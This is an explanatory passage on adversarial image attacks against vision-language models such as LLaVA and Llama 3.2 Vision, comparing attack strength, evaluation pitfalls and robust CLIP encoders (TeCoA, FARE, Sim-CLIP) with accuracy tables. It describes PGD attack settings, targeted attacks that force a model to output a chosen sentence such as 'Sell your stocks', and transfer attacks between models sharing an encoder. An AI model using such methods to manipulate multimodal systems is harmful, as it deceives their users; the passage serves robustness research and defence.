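Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on two openly available models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, and max-norm budgets from 2/255 to 255/255. These are some of the accuracies:

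| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The results don't support Fox and colleagues' conclusion that Llama was more robust than LLaVA, which they based on Llama losing fewer points at large budgets. They show two of the warning signs of a failing attack: LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly at 255/255, a budget that puts no limit on the attacker, and Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up. As a share of its original accuracy, Llama lost more than LLaVA at budgets up to 16/255.

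Several choices could have weakened the attack. It took only 5 to 30 steps and computed gradients in half precision. The loss formula contains the image and the question but no answer, so it is unclear which text the attack was making less likely. The scoring was also lenient, accepting any answer that contained a human answer or formed part of one, so "man" would count as correct if someone had written "woman".

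Schlarmann and colleagues got very different results when they attacked the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same image encoder. They ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD against each reference answer in half precision, then attacked the surviving images again in single precision. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at a budget of 2/255 and to zero at 4/255.

### Making the image encoder robust

LLaVA reads images through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors and places matching pairs close together. LLaVA's developers kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a language model to use its output. A robust version of the encoder can replace the original without changes to the rest of LLaVA if it gives the same output on ordinary images.

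An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder adversarially to match ImageNet photographs with the names of their classes. This can distort the vectors for anything outside those classes. The loss also depends only on the directions of the vectors, so training can change their lengths, which LLaVA uses. Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method called FARE, which needs no labels and minimises

max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖²

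Here φ is the encoder being trained, φ_original is the unmodified CLIP encoder, and z is any image within the budget around x. The loss is small only if φ gives every perturbed image nearly the same vector that φ_original gives the clean one. As in virtual adversarial training, the search must start away from the clean image because the two encoders are identical at first.

They solved the inner problem with ten steps of PGD and trained for two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2 with each encoder:

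| Encoder | Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

The two methods give similar robustness on this task, but FARE preserves more accuracy on clean images. Even with the best encoder, LLaVA loses about half its accuracy at 4/255.

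Robust encoders did much better against attacks that try to make LLaVA write one exact sentence, such as "Sell your stocks". These attacks succeeded on all 150 attempts at 2/255 with the original encoder, but never succeeded at either budget with the two encoders trained at 4/255. With 500 steps instead of 10,000, the attack on the original encoder succeeded only 59.3% of the time at 2/255, which would have made the undefended model look partly robust.

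Perturbed images made to attack one model can also fool another that uses the same encoder. Images made for OpenFlamingo, which combines the same CLIP encoder with a different language model, cut LLaVA's photo-captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5. (The score measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.) When LLaVA used the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it scored 108.8 on those images.

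The robust encoder is worse at some tasks far from its training data. Schlarmann and colleagues also used CLIP to classify images from 13 datasets other than ImageNet by matching them to class names. FARE training at 4/255 lowered average accuracy on clean images from 73.1% to 61.1%, and accuracy on satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%. With the robust encoder, LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were in a picture.

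*Sim-CLIP* (2024) trains the encoder to give an image and its perturbed version vectors that point in the same direction. It reports better robustness than earlier robust versions of CLIP, with equal or better quality on ordinary images. Its training objective ignores the vectors' lengths, which is one of the two faults that Schlarmann and colleagues found in TeCoA.
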